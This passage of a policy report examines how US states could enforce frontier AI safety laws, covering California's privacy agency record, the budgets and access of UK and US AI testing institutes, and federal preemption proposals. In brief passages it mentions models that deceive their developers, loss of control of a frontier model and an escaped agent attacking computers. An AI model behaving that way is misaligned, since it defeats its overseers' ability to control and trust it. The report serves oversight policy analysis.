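The attorney general also enforces the privacy act, but has to go to court. The California Privacy Protection Agency's enforcement division investigates a company and brings the case to the agency's own board, which decides the outcome, according to the agency's *Board decisions*. If the attorney general wants to take over a case, the agency must pause its own. Once the agency has decided a case, the attorney general cannot sue over the same violation.

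Business groups disliked this arrangement from the start. According to CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency*, companies had accepted the original 2018 law partly because the attorney general was its only enforcer, and Proposition 24 changed that two years later.

The attorney general could also enforce the privacy act, and did so while the agency was hiring. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office obtained its first penalty under the act, $1.2 million from the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in August 2022, when the agency still had no final rules.

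Bonta has also won larger sums than the agency. *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date* (Duball) reports settlements of $2.75 million with Disney and $1.55 million with Healthline Media. In May 2026 General Motors agreed to pay $12.75 million for selling drivers' location and driving data. The three settlements total about $17 million, compared with about $9.5 million for the agency's nine fines against companies that are not data brokers.

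The comparison somewhat overstates the attorney general's record. Four district attorneys joined the General Motors case and the agency supported it, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy*. The case also relied on the Unfair Competition Law. The record penalty was less than the roughly $20 million General Motors allegedly made from selling the data.

The agency is most useful in smaller and more technical cases. It has brought 17 actions against data brokers, many of them obscure firms that a busy attorney general would probably have ignored. Two of its research technologists helped investigate Hertz, and the resulting order is correspondingly detailed. Hertz must test its opt-out tools every quarter, on different browsers and mobile platforms, and review each new tracker before adding it to a website (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Vehicle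 Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). FedEx must meet similar requirements for three years (Hunton, *CalPrivacy Fines FedEx $2.975 Million for CCPA Violations Involving Online Tracking*, 2026).

Orders like these probably matter more than the fines. An order to run a particular test every quarter and keep the results would change what a frontier developer does. If Bonta wins changes like this in the OpenAI case, someone with technical knowledge will have to write them.

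### The fight over automated decisions

Proposition 24 also required the agency to write rules on automated decisions, such as the use of software to help choose employees or tenants. The board adopted these rules in July 2025, three years after the same July 2022 deadline.

The first open split was within the board. In July 2024 it declined to start the formal process for a package of rules that also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, partly because members disagreed about how much the rules should cover, according to JD Supra (2024). Board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for the privacy measure Proposition 24, criticized the draft as too broad.

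The board went ahead that November over Mactaggart's objection. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that a privacy agency was trying to regulate AI in general and that compliance would cost companies billions of dollars. In April 2025 Governor Newsom wrote to the agency, also warning of costs and unintended consequences for the state's technology industry.

The board narrowed the rules within weeks. It removed the references to artificial intelligence and the provisions on ads based on what people do online. It also limited the definition of an automated decision to cases where software replaces human judgment or comes close to replacing it. For example, an employer's software might score job applicants and a manager might pick from the top ten. The earlier draft could have covered this if the scores were a key factor in the choice. Under the final version,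 the employer can avoid the rules if the manager understands the scores, considers other information and has real authority to overrule the scores. Employers already using such software have until January 2027 to comply, more than six years after the vote.

The board had strong formal protections against political pressure. The governor appoints only two of its five members, and guaranteed funding makes it hard to deprive the agency of money. But members still had to consider possible lawsuits, legislation overriding them, and their next request for staff, which would be decided in the governor's budget. Some of the objections may also have persuaded them on the merits. Mactaggart's criticism came well before the governor's letter, so one can't attribute all the cuts to political pressure.

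An AI commission would probably face stronger opposition than the privacy agency did, because a rule about frontier models could delay a single company's most valuable product, while the privacy rules affected many industries a little. Guaranteed funding and members appointed by different officials would help the commission survive, but it could still lose its rules.

### What a frontier AI regulator could expect

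A frontier AI office should be able to start enforcing sooner than the privacy agency did. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set out companies' main duties in the statutes, so enforcement does not have to wait for a long rulemaking. The office would also have far fewer companies to watch, and could read every document that large frontier developers publish. By comparison, the privacy agency estimates that one rule change it proposed in November 2026 would affect about 50,000 businesses (Hunton, *CalPrivacy Proposes Amendments to Strengthen Opt-Out Preference Signal Compliance*, 2026).

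An office that recruited investigators immediately might need a year to hire them and, at the privacy agency's pace, another 18 months to finish a case. That suggests, as a rough guess, a first penalty after two and a half years, which seems more realistic than a few months or the full 52 months. The withdrawn ballot initiative gave its AI Safety Commission 180 days to start operating, but the privacy agency had only seven posts 16 months after the vote.

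Finding violations would be much harder for an AI office than for the privacy agency. Anyone with a web browser and some technical skill can check whether a website ignores an opt-out signal, and people can ask companies for a report of the data held about them. The General Motors case started when one person found location data in such a report, as a prosecutor recalled in WTOP News' *GM just paid a record penalty for breaking California privacy law* (2026), and journalists then pursued the story. A member of the public has no way to notice that a developer skipped a test for biological weapons risk. An AI office could learn a good deal from complaints about chatbots that upset their users, but almost nothing about whether a company followed its safety framework.

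An AI office would therefore depend much more on inspections and audits, where the privacy agency has achieved the least. The agency received approval for two audit posts in 2023 and was looking for a chief auditor that September. In August 2026 Chitambira still listed developing the audit team among the agency's future budget needs. The agency can manage without an audit team for a while because thousands of people alert it to possible violations.

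Frontier developers would also have more reason to fight than Honda, Tractor Supply, PlayOn and Hertz, which all settled. Fixing a cookie banner costs those companies little, but a developer accused of breaking its own framework would be defending its reputation for safety and perhaps its release schedule.

California could limit the damage from a slow start by leaving the attorney general's powers in place while a new AI agency hires, as Proposition 24 did for the privacy agency. It should also expect to replace the new agency's leaders repeatedly. Smalley (2026) reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that Tom Kemp, who succeeded Soltani as the privacy agency's executive director, is leaving in December 2026 after less than two years. The privacy agency also has an acting head of enforcement.

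## National AI testing institutes: the staff and money that technical oversight takes

Governments can test AI models themselves instead of relying on auditors hired by developers. The UK already employs specialists to do this at its AI Security Institute, as does the United States at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. Neither body enforces a transparency law, but their budgets are the best guide to what a state would have to spend to check developers' safety claims itself.

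### Budgets and staff

The British institute is by far the larger of the two. The UK's science department (DSIT, 2025) budgeted £66 million for it in 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029–30, enough to maintain its current operations. The government has since promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't specify a period. Spread over four years, the money would raise the planned yearly budget by half.

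DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that by July 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute's total headcount is higher because it also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million of the $55 million it set aside for NIST's AI work in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news site Transformer, also counts half of a two-year federal loan, for a total of about $15 million. It reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's, apparently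 because it leaves out the loan.

The Trump administration wants to expand CAISI. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests $16 million and 34 posts on top of a base of $11 million, which would bring the total to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million. Judging by the job titles, 29 of the 34 posts are technical, including AI evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive hacking. As of early November 2026, CAISI was still funded at $10 million a year.

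Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would provide $20 million a year, but he thinks CAISI needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $100 million would be slightly more than the British institute's planned budget before the extra £120 million.

### What testing costs beyond salaries

A full year's pay for the 34 new posts would come to $4.9 million, less than a third of the increase NIST requested. Much of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services, equipment and staff benefits. The whole increase works out at about $472,000 per post.

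With the extra money, CAISI was expected to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 instead of four, and twelve instead of five by 2029. Each additional report would cost about $4 million in 2027 and about $2.3 million by 2029. These figures overstate the cost of a single evaluation, because the money also pays for research and for tests that don't lead to a published report. Even so, no state office now planned could afford many evaluations at close to that price.

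Computing power is one reason for the expense. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A model that fails to break into a computer system on a small computing budget may succeed on a larger one, so a test on the smaller budget can make it look safer than it is. The institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and no state enforcer has anything similar.

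A state could start much smaller, with a team of five. At NIST's cost per post, that team would need about $2.4 million a year, just under a quarter of DIGIT's reported budget. Getting access to the models would be harder for a state than funding the team.

### Access by agreement

The British institute tests models before release because developers let it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that it "collaborates with leading AI developers" to measure what their models can do and to recommend safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). When asked in Parliament in October 2025 about giving the institute binding regulatory functions, the government described the institute's job as "rigorous, scientific research" (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

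Developers have reason to cooperate because expert testers can find weaknesses before customers or attackers do, and because they can cite the testing in their own safety reports. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, and its findings are not binding. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department blocked access to the model in 2026, but according to Transformer, the results had little influence on the decision.

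A state attorney general can subpoena a developer's test records but may have no staff who understand them. The national institutes, which do have such staff, can't demand the records. None of the three state transparency laws gives officials a right to test an unreleased model.

A state team could still buy access to a released model and try to verify the developer's claims about it. This would expose some false claims about safeguards, but it would reveal little about models that a company uses only internally, or about what a released model can do when its safeguards are off.

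### The pay gap

The available figures measure slightly different things, so they are only roughly comparable. The pounds are converted at $1.33.

| Group | Yearly amount per person | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New York's Department of Financial Services | About $158,000 | Average payroll, all occupations |
| New technical posts at CAISI | $143,913 or $169,279 | Salary, without benefits |
| Senior researchers at the British institute | £125,000 to £145,000 ($166,000 to $193,000) | Base salary and technical allowance, without pension |
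| California research industry | About $216,000 | Average wage in the Encina Advisors study |

CAISI's new specialists would earn about as much as the average employee of New York's financial regulator, including clerks. A state could therefore match CAISI's pay without exceeding its own pay scale, but it would be competing for staff with a national body that does more interesting work.

The pay gap with AI companies is much wider but harder to measure. The $216,000 average covers junior staff and research in many sciences, so it surely understates what a leading AI company pays an experienced researcher, who may also receive valuable shares. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

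If a company offered such a specialist $500,000 a year, a figure chosen for illustration, CAISI's higher salary would be about a third of that, and the British institute's top rate for researchers would be less than two-fifths. Ten specialists at $500,000 would cost a state $5 million in salaries, nearly half of DIGIT's reported budget. But if eight developers shared that cost through New York's levy, each would pay $625,000. An office funded by a levy could afford competitive pay for a few people, if state pay rules and the legislature allowed it.

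### How governments recruit anyway

The UK pays technical staff a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness London, UK*, a 2025 advertisement reposted by IT Jobs Watch, offered the most senior researchers a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The allowance more than doubled their pay without changing the scale for everyone else. According to the AI Security Institute, the 28.97% employer pension contribution applies only to the base salary.

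A scheme like this can leave managers earning less than their staff. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement for its next director, *Director AISI*, offers between £100,000 and £162,500, so a director at the lower end would earn less than some of the researchers. A state would have to accept similar differences, and a biologist at DIGIT might earn more than the head of the department.

Governments also use people outside their permanent staff. The British institute takes on staff through secondments and consulting contracts, and it has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. Kratsios wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods in government before they return to industry or research. New York is relying partly on its new center at Binghamton University to review frameworks. Governments can also hire contractors, but New York's financial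 regulator expected them to cost nearly as much as its own staff.

Some specialists accept lower pay for the chance to influence policy or see models before release. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's model alignment work. A state office without access to unreleased models would have less to offer such people.

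Hiring from the companies a government oversees has risks. An official hired for two years may be reluctant to anger a future employer, and political opponents can use a recruit's past employer against them. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The withdrawn California ballot initiative would have barred many people from these companies from serving as commissioners. A better rule for technical staff would let them join but keep them off cases involving a recent employer.

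Money doesn't solve every hiring problem. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* also cites rigid promotion structures and slow security clearances, which can exclude experts who haven't lived in the UK for long. State offices could avoid some of this delay because checking a published framework requires no classified information, though detailed work on biological weapons might.

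### Which violations take a specialist to prove

Lawyers and clerks can enforce much of a transparency law. New York's larger penalties cover four kinds of violation, and an ordinary investigator could establish part of each from documents.

| Violation | What lawyers and clerks can establish | What takes a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late document | Whether the company published or sent it on time | Whether a technical section has enough detail |
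| Unreported incident | Whether the company reported a known death or injury by the deadline | Whether a model's deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Departure from the framework | Whether a promised test took place | Whether a poor test fulfilled the promise |
| False statement | Whether it contradicts the company's own emails or records | Whether a claim about a model's abilities is true |

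The middle column covers some serious misconduct. In the earlier example of the skipped biological weapons test, a lawyer with no scientific training could see from the company's records that the test never took place. The company wrote the promise itself, so the state doesn't have to prove that the test was necessary or that the model is dangerous.

Suppose a developer promises to test how well each model can hack. It tests a model with a small computing budget, the model fails, and the developer publishes a report describing the risk as low. A clerk or a lawyer would find no missing documents or broken promises. A specialist who knew of the British institute's warning would ask how much computing the developer allowed and what happened with more. If the model had succeeded in an internal test with a larger budget, the published report might well be a false statement about catastrophic risk.

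An office without specialists would probably never ask for that second test. It would also be at a disadvantage in court, where the people who built the model could testify for the developer and the state would need an expert who could answer them.

So a small office of lawyers and clerks could enforce the deadlines and any promise specific enough to check against records. Such an office is worth having, particularly while the laws are new and companies are still learning what they must file. But it would usually fail to notice if a test that a company had promised and carried out was worthless.

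Three to five specialists couldn't repeat every developer's tests, but they could read the risk assessments, pick out the few that looked wrong and tell the lawyers which records to demand. A sensible first team would include someone who designs model evaluations, a computer security expert and a biologist.

### What a state could borrow

The British institute publishes its research and lets anyone use Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free. State specialists could start with Inspect instead of building their own tools. They could also compare the vulnerabilities the institute reports with what a developer says in its state filings.

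The institute's unpublished results would be more useful than its published ones, but a state shouldn't count on seeing them. Developers share sensitive information because the institute can't punish them. If a confidential finding led to a lawsuit in New York, other developers might restrict the institute's access, which would hurt Britain more than the lawsuit helped New York.

CAISI would be a more natural partner, but it is unreliable in late 2026. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. In November it had no permanent leader, had lost staff and was informally reporting to a White House office, ABC News reported. The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. White House officials object to separate state AI laws, so a state that depended on CAISI's evidence could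 lose it in the middle of a case.

Independent evaluators are the more practical source of help. A state could contract with a university or a testing firm in advance, so that experts are available in the first days after an incident. The contract should require the experts to disclose work for developers and to stay out of cases involving their clients. The office would still need someone who can give them the right questions and recognize a weak answer.

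California, New York and Illinois could also hire a team together. Their laws impose similar duties on the same few companies, so one expert analysis of a developer's framework would be useful in all three states. If they split the cost equally, each state would pay about $800,000 a year for the five-person team. The states would need an agreement on handling confidential filings, and each attorney general would still decide separately whether to sue.

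## Federal rules and the limits they set on state enforcement

As of early December 2026, no act of Congress overrides California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, and no public lawsuit appears to challenge them. California can therefore enforce its law now, and New York and Illinois can start on 1 January 2027. It is uncertain how long the states will keep this power. President Trump has been trying to stop states from regulating AI since December 2025, and a bill in Congress was written to replace all three laws with federal rules. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the bill's Democratic author is now rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand.

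### What the executive order of December 2025 can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The order required the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would forbid conflicting state laws, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026).

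In the meantime, the order put financial pressure on states through a $42.5 billion federal program for extending broadband. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to their "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after they pay to build networks. A state that lost this money would keep its AI law, so the threat works only if legislators care more about the money than the law. States could also challenge the condition in court, because Congress sets the conditions on federal grants and the president can't add new ones on his own.

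The administration was slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws was still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

An executive order cannot void a state statute. The Constitution ranks federal statutes and treaties above state law, but a presidential order only directs federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas courts follow an international court's ruling that Congress had not made binding. The order gave the task force's lawyers no new law to rely on. To stop a state from enforcing its statute, the federal government needs an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress authorized an agency to write, or a court ruling that the statute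 is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. A policy statement is a weak tool because it records an agency's opinion and doesn't bind courts. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's opinion that its labeling rules preempted state lawsuits. The FTC's argument would also be hard to extend to California's SB 53, which doesn't tell companies what their models should say.

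The FTC is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Federal law lets it act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and California's Unfair Competition Law covers similar ground, so both governments can pursue the same conduct. If OpenAI settled with the FTC, it could argue to a California judge that further orders were unnecessary, but the state's claims would remain.

Voluntary arrangements don't displace state law either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions a recent order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, and the industry adopted a voluntary accord in September 2026. A developer that takes part in both may still have to file an incident report with California. If it broke a public promise made under the accord, a state attorney general could try to treat the promise as misleading advertising.

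Political pressure has achieved more than the order's legal measures. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill much like SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a sitting state senator and plans to reintroduce it. Such letters can discourage legislators from passing a bill, but they do not affect the three laws that governors have already signed.

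### The federal bill of June 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June 2026. The draft adopted the states' computing threshold, their $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers and most of their rules on safety frameworks. It would have created a much stronger enforcer than any state has.

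CAISI, the federal testing center, would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs), reviewed their reports and referred violations to the US attorney general. The draft authorized $100 million a year for this work, let CAISI charge fees to developers and IVOs, and allowed it to pay specialists up to the vice president's salary.

Every large frontier developer would have had to hire a licensed IVO within a year and again every six months. Auditors in Illinois will check only whether a company keeps its promises, but the federal IVOs would also have judged whether those promises were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. They would have had access to a company's staff, systems and documents. If an IVO learned that one of its favorable findings was no longer valid, it would have had seven days to tell CAISI.

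The maximum fine was $1 million per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. If the developer in the earlier example had skipped its promised biological weapons test and taken 30 days to correct the problem, it could have owed $30 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The US attorney general could also have asked a court to order compliance.

The draft would also have covered incidents that SB 53 probably misses. The draft defined a critical safety incident to include any loss of control of a frontier model and any failure of its safeguards, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

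In return, states would have lost the power to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covered everything a company does before deployment, including testing a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could have kept general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and rules on how people use AI.

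Trahan's office said the draft would federalize the three frontier safety laws and displace two other California measures. According to Saxena in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), these were AB 2013, which requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of SB 942, on watermarks for AI content. The law firm DLA Piper said more cautiously in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt the three frontier laws.

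DLA Piper's caution was justified, because some state duties might have survived. A report published on the day of a model's release is arguably about deployment. Rules on internal use are harder to classify. For the purpose of displacing state laws, the draft defined "deploy" as making a model "available for use", without requiring that anyone outside the company could use it, so California could have argued that a model OpenAI's own staff use every day is already deployed. Courts would have had to decide separately whether each duty in SB 53 survived.

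The bill's timing was a more serious problem. State laws would have lost their force as soon as it passed into law, but companies would have had a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first IVO. For up to a year, there might have been no statute in the United States that required a developer to follow a safety framework. The federal duties and the ban on state laws would both have expired after three years. California's privacy agency took 52 months to issue its first fine under the privacy act, so a federal regulator working at the same pace would have lost its powers before it punished anyone.

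### From a freeze to a floor

Hendrix reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that two technology trade groups supported the draft act, while the union federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge scrutinized its preemption clause. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

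The sponsors then split the draft into several bills. They put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, and narrowed its preemption clause after seven weeks of feedback. This helped win over Public Knowledge, whose support Trahan called "critical" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December, but the bill still appears to be in committee.

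| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's rewrite, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal overseer | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Full text not published |
| Outside checks | Licensed IVO every six months | Yearly audit for large developers, plus continuing IVO assessment for the very largest | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
| Halting a model | No emergency power | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Full text not published |
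| State laws displaced | Laws on model development, for three years | "New substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Only laws less strict than the federal one |

The July version covers companies based on their spending, and defines a very large frontier developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. An emergency order could last 45 days if based on a preliminary finding, or 90 days, with the option to renew, if based on a full one. A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

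According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July preemption clause was aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Under its wording, however, a state could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not "new". The clause also left out some powers states are now considering. For example, California's proposed power to shut down a dangerous model is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports, so it might have survived even if the clause preempted SB 53's reporting duties.

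Trahan's summary of 19 November replaces this clause with "floor preemption", which makes the federal rules a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) explains that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may have to proceed without him.

Any bill that fails to pass by early January must start again in the new Congress. The next House will have at least 259 Democrats and the Senate 56. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but opponents in the Senate can usually block one that has fewer than 60 votes. A presidential veto would be a bigger obstacle, because an override would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate even if every Democrat voted for it. Trump might well refuse to sign a federal floor, since the White House's March 2026 framework said that states "should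 not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

Other proposals are less advanced. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed combining preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate bipartisan safety bill.

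### Whether differing state rules are a problem

Technology companies argue that a separate rulebook in every state wastes money and slows the spread of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, and $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 on all kinds of subjects, so its estimate is almost no help in judging the cost of three similar laws that apply to a few very large companies.

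CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has a better argument about conflicting laws. At a debate on 1 December 2026, he pointed to states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it, as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Schruers also warned that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most.

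Neither problem has appeared with the frontier laws. No state forbids what another requires, so a developer can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty, though it must also file two registrations and pay two levies. Most small businesses are exempt because they don't train frontier models.

The industry's case will become stronger if states adopt the powers they are now discussing. Under New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training. That would affect which models people in Texas can buy, although Texans have no vote in New York. A national regulator is better suited to make such a decision, if a competent one exists.

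The states point out that Congress has passed no frontier safety law, and argue that they can try out different rules for Congress to copy. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Fiefia, who signed the letter. The lawmakers warned that companies would use the freeze in court to get other state laws struck down.

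But Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the main subject of the frontier laws. The states' best argument is therefore that they should do this work until a federal office can take over. Their claim to keep it afterwards is weaker. The June draft's mistake was to displace the state laws before its replacement was ready.

### Two constitutional objections

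A company can also ask a court to strike down a state law without waiting for Congress. The best-known suits, by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, challenged Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Colorado replaced that act with a narrower one in May 2026, before any court had ruled, so the suits don't show how courts would treat the frontier laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 and would find it awkward to challenge, so a trade association is more likely to sue.

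The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have concluded that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden that trade too heavily. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and outside businesses alike fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all of California's pork came from other states, so farmers in those states had to rebuild their barns or give up Californian customers. The justices disagreed about how to weigh such burdens, but they held that a law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

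Under *Ross*, the objection that the frontier laws burden interstate commerce is weak. The laws treat local and outside developers alike, and writing reports costs a company with $500 million in revenue far less, relative to its size, than rebuilding barns costs a farmer. The objection is strongest against rules on internal use, because the pork in *Ross* was on sale in California, while Illinois might ask about a model that never leaves a laboratory in San Francisco. Illinois could answer that an escaped agent can attack a computer in Chicago as easily as one in California, and the 2026 break-ins make that answer plausible.

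The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel a company to speak. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which lets a state require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply this exception to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state services, including abortion.

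Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, bear more directly on transparency rules. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to express views on disputed political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to making companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content. Those assessments would have gone to the state, not the public, so keeping a report confidential doesn't necessarily avoid a First Amendment problem.

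A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is just as disputed, and that a safety framework forces it to take a position. The state would reply that SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and requires it only to report what it does about them. The state could also point out that the court in *NetChoice* was worried about the particular risk companies had to report, that children would encounter speech the state disliked. The danger of a model escaping its developer's control is of a different kind, but a model that explains how to make a weapon is a harder case because the harm comes from what the model tells people.

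Some duties are much safer from legal challenge than others. Requirements to report a model's release date or an incident are safer because they cover plain facts, and so are rules against misleading customers, which states have long enforced. Requirements to publish summaries of risk assessments are more open to challenge because the summaries contain judgments. Illinois's audit rule may be the most open to challenge because it makes a company publish an outsider's criticism of its conduct. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company did what it promised, which is usually a matter of fact.

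The states would probably win most of a compelled speech case, though that is less certain than a win in a Commerce Clause case. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, so courts could uphold a duty in one state and strike down the same duty in another.

### How SB 53 makes room for federal rules

California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to those rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to use the federal standard must notify the office, and from then on breaking that standard counts as breaking SB 53.

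California could make voluntary federal guidance binding on developers that choose to follow it. If CAISI published good guidance on reporting incidents and California designated it, those developers could face a state penalty for departing from it. But the federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state might not learn of incidents.

Deciding whether a federal standard is equivalent would take some expertise. The June draft would have required reports of many more break-ins than SB 53 does, but not of models that deceive their developers. An official would have to decide whether the wider coverage makes up for the omission. The equivalence provision covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a framework and reports on new models. In New York, DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to match its forms to federal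 ones, which would remove some duplicate paperwork without giving up the state's own reports.

### What would be left for a state agency

If Congress displaced the state laws completely, dedicated offices would lose the most. DIGIT's levy can cover only the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so if the state were barred from enforcing the act, the office would probably lose its income and most of its work. Its staff would move to other jobs. If the federal law then expired after three years, as the June draft would have, New York would have to hire and train a new team. Illinois's emergency management agency would also lose its levy, but it has other work.

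Attorneys general would lose much less. The June draft and the July bill both preserve general state laws, and California is suing OpenAI under those laws. OpenAI might argue that a suit over its internal tests in effect regulates model development, but the June draft expressly protects laws "of general applicability". California could no longer base a claim on a violation of SB 53 itself, but it could still claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

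Under a federal floor, state offices would keep their powers wherever state law is stricter, and companies would argue about what "stricter" means. Audit rules are harder to compare than minimum wages, where $16 is more than $15. Illinois requires one audit a year and makes the company publish a redacted report. The June draft required two audits a year and made them more thorough, but exempted the reports from public records requests. A resident of Illinois might prefer either system. Congress could avoid years of litigation by comparing the laws one duty at a time and naming an official to settle disputes. It could also list the state laws that survive.

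A federal law could also let states help enforce it, as both the June draft and the July bill would. A state attorney general could choose to receive incident reports and audit results, and could sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. The June draft would have given the US attorney general priority. A state could not have sued a company over a violation already covered by a federal suit, and would have had to pause its own case if a federal suit followed. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could therefore have filed a weak case to block or pause the state's.

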